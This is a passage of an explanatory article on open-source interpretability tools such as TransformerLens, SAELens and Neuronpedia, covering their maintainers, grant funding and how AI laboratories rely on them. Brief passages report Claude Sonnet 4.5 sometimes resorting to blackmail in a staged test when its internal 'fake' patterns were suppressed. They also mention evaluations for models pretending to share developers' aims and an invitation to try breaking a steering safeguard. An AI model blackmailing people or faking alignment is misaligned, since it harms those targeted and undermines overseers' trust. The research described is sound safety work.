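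The same post describes InterpKit, by Davide Zani, which runs common experiments with one command. For example, a single line steers GPT-2 towards "aquatic" and away from "earth" at layer 8, then prints the normal and steered text side by side. Chanin had Claude try to improve SAEs on its own, with SynthSAEBench to score each attempt.

Coding agents weaken the original case for a library. An agent can write the 25 lines of hooks in seconds, look up the names in each model's code and adapt the script when the names change, so a beginner no longer has to learn an interface first. Students on the latest ARENA course seem to have noticed this, since agentic coding was among the topics they most often asked the organisers to add.

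Shared code is now useful mainly for checking, because mistakes in hooks are easy to make and hard to see. For example, an agent patching the output of a GPT-2 layer might write `output[0][:, 9]` to get the vector at position 9, which was correct when layers still returned tuples. In versions where they don't, the same expression selects entry 9 of the vector at every position. If the script saves and patches with the same expression, the shapes match and nothing crashes. The patch changes only one of the 768 numbers at each token, so the score will probably be close to 0, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't matter.

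An agent can test a patching script for this bug if someone tells it to. Patching every position at one layer should give a score of exactly 1, and the faulty script would fail that test. But the person has to know the test exists, and beginners are the least likely to know. A library's developers can write the test once for everyone. When an agent generates new hooks for each project, each set may have its own bugs, and two papers may disagree only because their code differs.

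Chanin's experiment shows another reason to keep shared tools. An agent that works unattended needs a reliable score, and SynthSAEBench provides one because its true features are known. Agents also don't make training cheaper, so people will still want published SAEs and transcoders.

Now that tools are easy to make, people also have trouble finding them. Lin and colleagues responded with Interpretability Explorer, a map of tools, papers and replications that anyone can add to. They were especially pleased with a project by Michael Kenney, a physical scientist, who applied a method from systems biology to attribution graphs. They thought agents were unlikely to borrow methods across fields like this for now.

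Agents often use the libraries as well. skills.sh's *transformer-lens-interpretability*, a file of instructions that people can give to a coding agent, describes TransformerLens as the de facto standard for models like GPT and lists the experiments the library suits. It also names Bryce Meyer as the maintainer, which was out of date by February 2026. An agent that relies on the file may therefore miss `TransformerBridge` and could write new code for a class that the developers plan to remove.

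## Who maintains the tools and who pays

Most of these tools have had one or two maintainers at a time, often funded by grants of a year or less. The maintainers answer bug reports, review changes proposed by outsiders and keep up with new models. TransformerLens keeps changing maintainers, which is why its instruction file for coding agents still names Bryce Meyer in that role.

### Four maintainers in four years

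Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022 and soon joined Google DeepMind, where he now leads the interpretability team. Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher, took over, and the package page for version 1.6.1 names him as maintainer. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supported work on AI risk, gave him $50,000 in February 2023 for six months of research on decision transformers, according to its grant list *April 2023* (2023). The grant wasn't for software, so he probably maintained the library around his research.

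By early 2024 Bloom was busy with sparse autoencoders, and at the end of March he asked Meyer to take over TransformerLens. Meyer was a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience and no research background. He started part time in April and hoped to work on the library full time for at least a year.

Jonah Larson, also a software engineer, had worked with Meyer on several projects in an earlier job and heard about TransformerLens from him. Larson began contributing in autumn 2025 and became primary maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back. Meyer had designed most of version 3.0 and helped Larson finish it. By mid-2026 the library's front page listed both as maintainers.

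Each of the last two maintainers got the job because the previous one knew them. Hundreds of projects depend on the library, but it had no organisation to advertise the post or pay someone between maintainers.

### Decode Research

Decode Research, a very small organisation founded by Bloom and Johnny Lin, builds and runs Neuronpedia and looks after SAELens. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) describes Lin as the site's primary contributor. Decode's fiscal sponsor is Ashgro, a charity that receives donations and handles paperwork for AI safety projects. Decode's donation page, *Decode*, covers both tools and names David Chanin, who maintains SAELens, as a donor.

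Bloom has since left and now runs the White Box Evaluations Team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The team mainly uses interpretability to estimate the risk that a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. Curt Tigges left in 2025, and Hugging Face's *Goodfire* page lists him on Goodfire's team.

Tigges's departure worried Nanda. In a comment on Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects*, he praised Lin's engineering but called Tigges the main person at Decode with a research background. Nanda had asked Chanin, a co-author of the work on feature absorption, to apply for money to fill the gap. Chanin has since continued to fix and update SAELens, and five of the SAE releases on Neuronpedia's front page are his.

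Nanda, Bloom and Tigges all still work on interpretability, so the field lost less than the tools did. Their new employers could offer steady jobs, which Decode could not easily match. Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026).

The other two tools, nnsight and circuit-tracer, have had steadier maintenance. David Bau's group at Northeastern University develops nnsight and runs NDIF. Michael Hanna, who co-wrote circuit-tracer as an Anthropic Fellow, was still maintaining it in July 2026.

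### Grants, and the gaps between them

Lin built a working version of Neuronpedia before he asked for money. In 2023 Austin Chen of Manifund gave him $2,500 for work already done, which Chen thought would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. Lin then received a $25,000 grant from "EV", presumably Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Long-Term Future Fund at the time. The grant seems to have lasted about three months.

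The money had run out by 9 February 2024, and Lin was paying the site's bills himself. He was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the coding, design and user support. In Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, he asked for $250,000 to run Neuronpedia for a year:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Taxes | $90,000 a year |
| Servers and databases | $3,000–5,000 a month |
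| Contractors and other help | $3,000 a month |
| Lin's living costs | $5,000–7,000 a month |

He called this close to the minimum. The site then ran GPT-2 small on ordinary processors, and even GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, would have needed expensive GPUs.

The Long-Term Future Fund then agreed to support Neuronpedia for a year. In spring 2024 it also gave Meyer $90,000 to work for a year as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens, according to Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens* (2026), which copies the fund's records. Two of the field's best-known tools therefore relied on the same fund for about a year.

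The fund's managers deliberately set stipends below market pay, often aiming for about 70 per cent of what they thought a person would earn in industry, especially if the person was new to them. They acknowledged that stipends came without health insurance or an office, and that some recipients could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI laboratory.

Meyer's stipend would have ended in spring 2025. That year he asked for donations on Manifund to build `TransformerBridge`. He wanted $10,000 for two months of his own time, or $5,000 a month, compared with $7,500 under the stipend. He also wanted $3,000 for Fabian, a mentee who had contributed to the library for a year. If the total reached $30,000, he could manage the library for the rest of 2025.

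Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, gave $13,000, exactly enough for Meyer's two months and Fabian's share. Chen added a small donation. In a later update, Meyer wrote that full-time development had funding until the end of the year but didn't say who provided it. The $30,000 may have come from other donors on the site or from elsewhere.

Nanda also gave Decode $6,800 so that Chanin could work on SAELens. The money came from a budget that Manifund lets him distribute. His Manifund profile shows that he has given much more for research, including $55,000 for four to six months of independent work on improving SAEs. In 2025 the tools depended a good deal on one person noticing that they needed help. Nanda declared a conflict of interest over TransformerLens because he had created it and several of his projects would benefit from the new version, though he had no financial stake.

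These are the grants with known dates:

| When | Recipient and purpose | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Bloom, six months of research | Long-Term Future Fund | $50,000 |
| 2023 | Lin, work already done on Neuronpedia | Chen, through Manifund | $2,500 |
| 2023 | Lin, Neuronpedia | "EV" | $25,000 |
| Spring 2024 | Meyer, a year on TransformerLens | Long-Term Future Fund | $90,000 |
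| 2025 | Meyer and Fabian, `TransformerBridge` | Nanda, through Manifund | $13,000 |
| 2025 | Chanin, SAELens | Nanda, through Manifund | $6,800 |

Decode's finances improved after the first year. In a later request for research money in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom wrote that Bloom's projects had received a total of more than $500,000 through Decode and Neuronpedia, about two years of Lin's 2024 budget. Neuronpedia now lists Open Philanthropy (a large grantmaker), the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters, but does not give amounts.

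The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund have stepped back and closed it, as they explain in *Closing the LTFF*. In August 2026 the fund's parent organisation, EA Funds, launched a replacement. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund makes "early-stage" grants, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, to individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with new projects. Meyer's stipend would fall within that range, but a library in its fifth year that mainly needs a maintainer may not fit the description.

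### NDIF and the laboratories

The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF, which offers free use of hardware that no grant in the table could have bought. Bau's university, Northeastern, has also received private money. Open Philanthropy gave it $1,095,017 in 2024 for research on the interpretability of language models, about twelve times Meyer's stipend. Open Philanthropy's grants database doesn't name the group that received the money, though Bau's is the most likely.

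A laboratory also has the advantage that much of the work on a tool is already paid for. Garcon, for example, ran on distributed systems that Anthropic's engineers had built earlier. When TransformerLens had trouble handling large batches of text in 2024, Meyer's plan relied on code that someone had shared with him and a volunteer who was looking through it.

### What thin maintenance did

The clearest evidence that TransformerLens was short of reviewers comes from Meyer's first month. Outsiders had been sending pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a maintainer has to check and accept, and many had waited a long time for a reply. Working part time, Meyer and the contributors dealt with all of them that month and merged about 30, from around 20 people. Some added support for Mixtral and Llama 3, so people had already written much of the code that users wanted.

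The issue tracker, the public list of bug reports and requests, took longer to clear and was still full when Meyer announced version 2.0. Memory leaks made the library slow with larger models. Every accepted change updated the online documentation immediately, so it described functions that users couldn't install yet. Large parts of the code had no tests.

Thin staffing also contributed to the slow support for new models, though even a larger team would have struggled while every architecture had to be rebuilt inside the library. `TransformerBridge` removed most of that work but took a long time to arrive. In 2025 Meyer expected to need two more months to reach a beta version, and he later kept it in beta so that it could cover "absolutely all use cases" of the old version. By then it covered about 90 per cent of them and could in theory load almost 5,000 models, compared with about 200 in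 version 2. The final release came in April 2026, two months after Larson took over, and still lacked four of the old loading options. Larson seems to have decided that an incomplete release was better for users than a longer wait.

Some gaps in testing remain. Mamba is not in the main verification suite, and the developers plan to reconsider adding it only if similar architectures become a priority or a user explicitly asks. The TransformerLens front page also had smaller signs of neglect in mid-2026. It listed Meyer and Larson as maintainers at the top but only Meyer further down, and it still described the SAE code removed two years earlier as code that "is being moved" to SAELens.

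Neuronpedia had 72 open issues in April 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, which collects data on open-source projects. This backlog is hard to judge because open issues can include feature requests as well as bugs, and popular projects attract more of both. Still, 72 is a lot for a site with one main contributor.

### Handovers, volunteers and Claude

None of these departures has ended a tool, though many open-source projects stop when their authors change jobs. TransformerLens survived three handovers, and the latest went better than a sudden departure would have because Larson had already been contributing for several months. SAELens has had a new major version since Bloom and Tigges left.

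Volunteers have also become more active. Larson reported many outside contributions in the first months of 2026, and in July Neuronpedia described a "surge" of them to SAELens and thanked four people by username. Neither gave a count. More contributions mean more code for Chanin and Larson to check, and in 2024 pull requests went unchecked because nobody had time.

The Claude-based tool that Larson announced would write only the foundation of an adapter, which a contributor would then finish and test. This should help most with the old complaint about missing models. But AI tools could also worsen the shortage of reviewers, because one person with a coding agent can now submit as many adapters in a week as 20 volunteers once did. The maintainer has less to read if automatic tests show that an adapter's outputs match Hugging Face's. For models outside the main test suite, such as Mamba, the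 maintainer has to read the code or rely on separate tests that somebody must write first.

### Who should pay

Grants have been cheap for what they bought. Meyer's $90,000 comes to about $180 for each of the roughly 500 public repositories that relied on TransformerLens, without counting private users. Small funders can also act quickly. Chen paid Lin for a game about neurons that few larger institutions would have considered, and later called it one of his most prescient grants.

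Funders like new work. Meyer's stipend was for maintaining TransformerLens and making "large changes to the code base", and his appeal on Manifund was mostly about a new feature. Routine maintenance is harder to assess. The Long-Term Future Fund considered $99,330 for a group that maintains websites and other digital infrastructure for AI safety (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). One manager strongly supported the grant and two others weren't convinced, but it passed in a vote. Oliver Habryka, another manager, argued that good infrastructure work often helps many people in small ways that are hard to document.

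In the same report, the fund raised its bar for interpretability grants because others were now funding and hiring in the field. That reasoning makes sense for research but is weaker for shared tools. Hiring an interpretability researcher doesn't fund maintenance of the library the researcher learned on, and the company may even hire away its maintainer.

AI laboratories could easily afford to fund this work, since a single $400,000 salary would cover Meyer's stipend more than four times over. But their priorities change. DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing SAEs in March 2025, and SAELens development might have stopped too if it had depended on that team's budget. Outsiders also use these tools to test laboratories' claims, which is another reason not to let any one laboratory provide most of the money.

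Public funding tends to last longer and can buy hardware, as NDIF shows, but it comes with conditions, such as NDIF's requirement of a US affiliation or collaborator. A university can employ people and manage a large award, but Decode, which is a few people with a fiscal sponsor, would probably struggle to win one. Governments can also employ the people who build tools, as the UK does with Bloom, although his job is to evaluate models, not to maintain SAELens.

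The cheapest improvement would be to pay one or two maintainers per tool for several years, with different kinds of funders splitting the cost. At 2024 rates, Lin's budget and Meyer's stipend together came to $340,000 a year, less than 0.25 per cent of what Goodfire raised in one round. Longer contracts would give departing maintainers time to train their successors, as Meyer trained Larson, though they wouldn't stop people from leaving for better jobs.

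Merging the projects would reduce the maintenance work, because some of it is duplicated. TransformerLens's adapters, nnterp's common names, the mappings for circuit-tracer's nnsight backend and interp-engine's hook points all record where the parts of the same models are. When Meyer let SAELens take over attaching SAEs to models in 2024, some maintenance work moved from TransformerLens to Decode.

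Going further and combining the code would take more work than it saved, at least at first. The work would fall to the same few people who already lack time to review the code, and existing users would have to migrate again. Developers would also lose separate implementations that they can check against each other, as Neuronpedia's team did with interp-engine. A shared format for adapters would avoid most of these problems. Each tool could keep its own code, and a volunteer, or Claude, would have to describe a new model only once.

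## Whether the AI laboratories depend on them

If the AI laboratories rely on these tools, they have a selfish reason to help pay for them. A laboratory could rely on a community tool by publishing results through it, building its own code on it, hiring people who learned interpretability with it, or using it to study the laboratory's unreleased models. A good test of each is to ask what would stop if the tool disappeared.

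### Publishing results through Neuronpedia

Seven of the nine releases featured on Neuronpedia's front page come from Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Anthropic's Fellows programme. OpenAI has a release further down the page.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) is a set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Its successor has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The paper *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. DeepMind published the weights and left the feature pages to Neuronpedia, which covers more than 64 million features from ten Gemma 3 models. Forty days after the release, Chanin and colleagues were still adding pages and labels for some of the models.

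OpenAI's release is a language model that writes Python code and has had most of its weights forced to zero. Each neuron connects to few others, so its circuits should be easier to follow. The model needed special treatment from Neuronpedia's team, as Lin and colleagues describe:

- The usual labelling method gave every neuron a label like "snippets of code", so the team wrote one for Python, which produces labels such as "for loop and its iterable".
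- Ordinary Python files contain comments and names that the model had never seen, so the team made a simplified set of example programs.
- Both signs of a neuron's activation carry meaning in this model, so the pages show the strongest positive and negative examples side by side.

Lin and colleagues warn that nobody has fully validated the result. Outside researchers Arnau Marin Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim have since started studying the model's individual weights by setting one to zero at a time and measuring how much the predictions change. They want to understand each weight well enough to write a short program that predicts when it matters.

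Among the AI laboratories, Anthropic has used Neuronpedia most. Its Fellows programme produced the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's activations that tracks how far the model has drifted from its usual character as a helpful assistant. A demonstration on the site shows two versions of Llama 70B side by side, one with its activations capped along that direction. The capped version is meant to be harder to push into harmful or flattering replies. The researchers invite visitors to try to break it, which they expect to be possible.

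Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) followed in May 2026. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study, one that describes an activation $h$ in a few paragraphs and one that tries to rebuild it from them. Training rewards the pair for making the reproduction $\hat h$ close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

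Here $\bar h$ is the average activation, so a pair that always returned the average would score 0 and a perfect pair would score 1. The researchers' pair reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score doesn't measure whether the text is readable, so to keep it readable the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, and penalised the writer for straying too far from where it started.

Neuronpedia runs two of the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, those for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. NLA explanations are sometimes wrong. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the explanation quotes a phrase about a white jacket that was nowhere in the text. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, ask volunteers for a good way to measure such errors, which would help everyone who uses the method. They also ask for NLAs for more models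 and for improvements to the training. Some volunteers have already trained NLAs. Andy Xu trained one for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. It handles simple concepts but did not show the model planning a rhyme, whereas Anthropic's NLA showed Claude doing so. Caleb DeLeeuw trained several for a small Gemma 4 model on a consumer graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory, according to a later post by Lin and Chanin.

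The Jacobian lens, introduced in July 2026, is a method for finding words that a model is likely to say later, even if not immediately. Researchers calculate how a small change to an activation would affect the model's later output and average this over many token positions. This gives one matrix per layer, which turns any activation into a ranked list of words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) applies the lens to a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in the list partway through Claude's layers, though it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

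Neuronpedia's version lists "spiders" first for a Qwen model. Neuronpedia added ten more models within a week of the launch. It now offers ready-made lenses for 36 models and asks for others, especially for models larger than Llama 70B. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) introduced an improved lens from the Fellows programme, also with a demonstration on Neuronpedia. This lens groups similar activations, calculates a matrix for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results.

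If Neuronpedia went offline, these demonstrations would disappear and the links in the laboratories' announcements would break. The research would continue, because the weights and training code are elsewhere and anyone can run a copy of Neuronpedia's software. Anthropic's lens library also includes a viewer that runs on the user's machine, according to the lenses' page on Hugging Face. Laboratories can also build and host public viewers, as OpenAI did for the SAEs it trained on GPT-2 small.

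Without these tools, the laboratories would lose a convenient way for outsiders to test their claims. Visitors to Neuronpedia can try their own prompts instead of seeing only the ones the researchers chose for a paper. The laboratories could pay for such a service themselves, but Anthropic doesn't release its own models, so it would have to run Google's and Meta's for the public. An independent host can run models from any laboratory that releases them.

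### Code that imports TransformerLens

Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, commenting on Manifund, said that over 500 public repositories rely on TransformerLens, including some from Meta Research, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and Decode Research.

The claim about Meta is correct for at least one project. *LM Transparency Tool*, by Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, describes a viewer that traces a prediction back to the attention heads and neurons that mattered for it. The code is in Meta's research account on GitHub, and SourcePulse's *llm-transparency-tool* confirms that the viewer uses TransformerLens to place its hooks. The total is harder to check because Ali doesn't explain the count, which could change a lot depending on whether it includes copies of other people's repositories.

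Even if the figure of 500 is right, the five examples are weak evidence about whether the laboratories depend on these libraries, because only Meta trains leading models. Redwood, METR and Apollo are independent groups that study risks from AI, and Decode maintains SAELens, which is itself built on TransformerLens.

The example code that OpenAI published with its GPT-2 SAEs loads the model through TransformerLens's `HookedTransformer` class. Anthropic's circuit-tracer inherits from the same class by default. Meta's researchers have also used circuit-tracer. Zheng Zhao and Michael Hanna extended it to load transcoders that Zhao and colleagues had trained at Meta, which keep a fixed number of features active.

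All of this is published code for open models, and most of it is meant to help outsiders repeat or extend the work. OpenAI probably used TransformerLens in its example because the people likely to download the SAEs already had it installed. Laboratories could also use the library in private code, but outsiders couldn't measure that use.

If TransformerLens disappeared from the internet, existing installations would keep working, because the library runs on the user's own machine. Meta's viewer would too. Problems would start when someone wanted to study a new model, or when a PyTorch update broke the old code. A laboratory's engineers could replace the few functions they need within days, and circuit-tracer already has an nnsight backend. The owners of other repositories that depend on TransformerLens, many of them students, would have a harder time.

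### People who learned on them

Several people who built or taught with the tools have moved to laboratories. Neel Nanda is the best-known example, though he had worked at Anthropic before he wrote TransformerLens, so a laboratory had already trained him when DeepMind hired him. Callum McDougall, who founded the ARENA course, had co-written the DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* by December 2025. Samuel Marks, who co-wrote dictionary_learning, which is built on nnsight, is an author of Anthropic's paper on NLAs.

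Some critics of SAEs have also moved to the laboratories. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels led the 2025 paper that found no consistent gain from SAE probes. Engels signed the DeepMind team's post later that year, and Kantamneni is a lead author of Anthropic's work on NLAs.

These cases show that people move from community projects to laboratories, but not that the laboratories hired them because of the tools. Someone who can write a widely used library or a good paper would probably be an attractive candidate anyway. The records are also biased towards well-known people, since a list of authors doesn't show whether a junior researcher learned on TransformerLens before joining a laboratory.

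Familiarity with the tools seems to matter very little for engineers. Anthropic's job advert for a *Research Engineer, Interpretability* requires five to ten or more years of experience building software, but no background in interpretability. It compares the work to training and serving large language models. It lists PyTorch and JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch, among the useful skills, and doesn't mention any of the five community tools.

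If the tools disappeared, researchers already at the laboratories would keep their skills, but ARENA would have to rebuild its interpretability week, and beginners would spend longer on their first experiments. The laboratories would notice a year or two later, if at all, when applicants were fewer or less experienced. Anthropic's Fellows programme and mentoring by DeepMind's researchers would soften the effect, since both train newcomers directly. The laboratories therefore do depend on the tools for hiring, but the effect is slow enough that they have little reason to think about it when a maintainer runs out of money.

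### Work on unreleased models

That Anthropic advert lists "Building Garcon" among its sample projects, so Garcon, the internal tool that inspired TransformerLens, was still in use or at least under construction at the time. Elhage and colleagues reported in 2021 that other teams at the company were also using it to explore models.

According to the rest of the advert, Anthropic's interpretability team runs its own customised software for serving models, which lets researchers edit activations in the middle of a run. Other projects include a system for steering models at scale and a pipeline that collects and shuffles petabytes of activations. For comparison, storing the activations for one of Joseph Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs would have taken less than a thousandth of a petabyte. The advert describes engineering as a bottleneck, partly because the team now contributes to safety audits with fixed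 deadlines.

Outsiders can't inspect the internals of the models in those audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. NLA explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to find faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers used the Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read a staged scenario designed to tempt it into blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 normally never resorted to blackmail, but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed its internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional".

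People outside Anthropic can run the same methods on Gemma or Llama, but they can't repeat these experiments because they don't have Claude's weights or the training data that explained the Russian replies. Lindsey expects more work of this kind because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and investigators increasingly want to know why a model misbehaved.

Google DeepMind has published one of its own libraries, Penzai. TransformerLens and nnsight let researchers intervene while a model runs, whereas *Penzai + Treescope* (2024) describes models as ordinary data structures that researchers can print, inspect and edit. Penzai is written in JAX and can spread a model over a cluster of TPUs, Google's own chips. According to Penzai's *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B*, one of the library's main goals is to support interpretability research on state-of-the-art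 models. That example uses an open model, though, so it is not evidence that DeepMind uses Penzai on Gemini.

The public tools are poorly suited to a laboratory's largest models for several reasons. TransformerLens and nnsight are built for PyTorch, so they can't be used on a model that exists only in JAX. Neuronpedia and NDIF run on outside servers, and a laboratory would be very unlikely to upload secret weights to either. The lack of an adapter for a private model is a smaller obstacle, because nnsight accepts any PyTorch network, and Meyer told donors that `TransformerBridge` would also work in closed environments, where a laboratory could write one configuration file for its model.

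Scale is harder to overcome. In February 2026 Goodfire set out to train an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. Anyone can download Kimi's weights, so the difficulties came from size alone. Goodfire wanted activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, or about 33 terabytes after compression. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* gives 100 tokens a second as an example of a naive speed, and at that rate collecting the activations would take about a year.

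To go faster, the engineers had to use a serving engine, and they chose SGLang, an open-source rival of vLLM. Its optimisations make activations hard to record:

- SGLang joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long row, and cuts long texts into pieces that it processes separately. The engineers had to label every activation so that they could put each text back together.
- Each of the eight GPUs holds only a slice of the model. The engineers recorded the residual stream just after the MLP's output had been added, where the GPUs had already combined their results.
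- SGLang can prepare the GPU's instructions in advance, which gets in the way of hooks that run only some of the time. Goodfire left this feature out, since it matters mainly for writing new text and they only needed to read existing text.
- Waiting for each activation to reach the computer's main memory would stall the GPU. The modified engine copies it to a reserved part of the GPU's own memory, and a separate thread moves it out while the model carries on.

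With these changes, eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second. Ten such machines would finish in

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000{,}000}{10 \times 14{,}000} \approx 21{,}400 \text{ seconds}$$

or about six hours, compared with nearly a week for a simpler approach on the same hardware. Goodfire then used the SAE to steer the model's written reasoning while it was working.

A laboratory with models of this size would face the same problems, but its engineers already know its serving software, so modifying that software is probably easier for them than adapting a library that students use on GPT-2. That advantage may shrink, because Neuronpedia's interp-engine, released six months after Goodfire's post, also works inside a fast serving engine. Lin describes it as suitable for companies that run interpretability in production, and its calculator for choosing GPUs accepts private models. Lin doesn't name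 a laboratory that has adopted interp-engine.

If all five tools disappeared, the audits of unreleased models would almost certainly go ahead. Laboratories publish little about their daily work, but some of their researchers probably try ideas on small open models with TransformerLens or nnsight first. Those researchers would lose a quick way to do that, though a coding agent could mostly replace it.

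### What the tools need from the laboratories

The tools' dependence on the laboratories is much easier to see. Anthropic developed circuit tracing, HeadVis, NLAs and the Jacobian lens, which are among Neuronpedia's main attractions. TransformerLens drew on Anthropic's work from the start, since Nanda modelled it on the company's Garcon tool.

Outside researchers also develop methods, and some of the laboratories' methods would have appeared without the laboratories. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Chalnev developed a very similar pair of models, also trained to rebuild activations from text, while they were working on theirs. The improved Jacobian lens includes an idea from a post on the forum LessWrong. But developing such a method on a model as large as Opus 4.6 takes resources that no independent group has.

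Trained components are a clearer case. Bloom's twelve SAEs for GPT-2 small have about 450 million parameters in total. Gemma Scope 2 has more than 2,000 times as many, and DeepMind needed 110 petabytes of storage to make it. Community members are still training SAEs, but on a smaller scale. The 14 that Lin and Chanin announced in the spring of 2026 each cover a single layer of one model, and the cloud company Modal donated the computing time for two of them. Single-layer SAEs are enough for browsing features in the middle of a model, but following a computation from one layer to the next requires components for every layer.

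The tools also need models to examine. Of the 40 that Neuronpedia lists, 37 come from companies: 18 from Google, 12 from Alibaba, three each from OpenAI and Meta, and one from DeepSeek. The other three come from nonprofits, two from the Allen Institute for AI and one from EleutherAI. Anthropic, which supplies most of the methods, made none of the 40, so it depends on its competitors for models the public can try those methods on.

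If the laboratories stopped cooperating, the tools would still work with the weights people had already downloaded. The research would gradually become a study of old models. New work could continue on the nonprofits' models, but these are far fewer and differ from the models most people use.

Google's withdrawal would hurt most, because it supplies nearly half of the models and by far the largest set of trained components. Its interpretability team stopped prioritizing SAEs nine months before it released Gemma Scope 2, so users can't count on a third version. For Gemma 4, Neuronpedia relies on SAEs that David Chanin trained, which cover one layer in each of three models.
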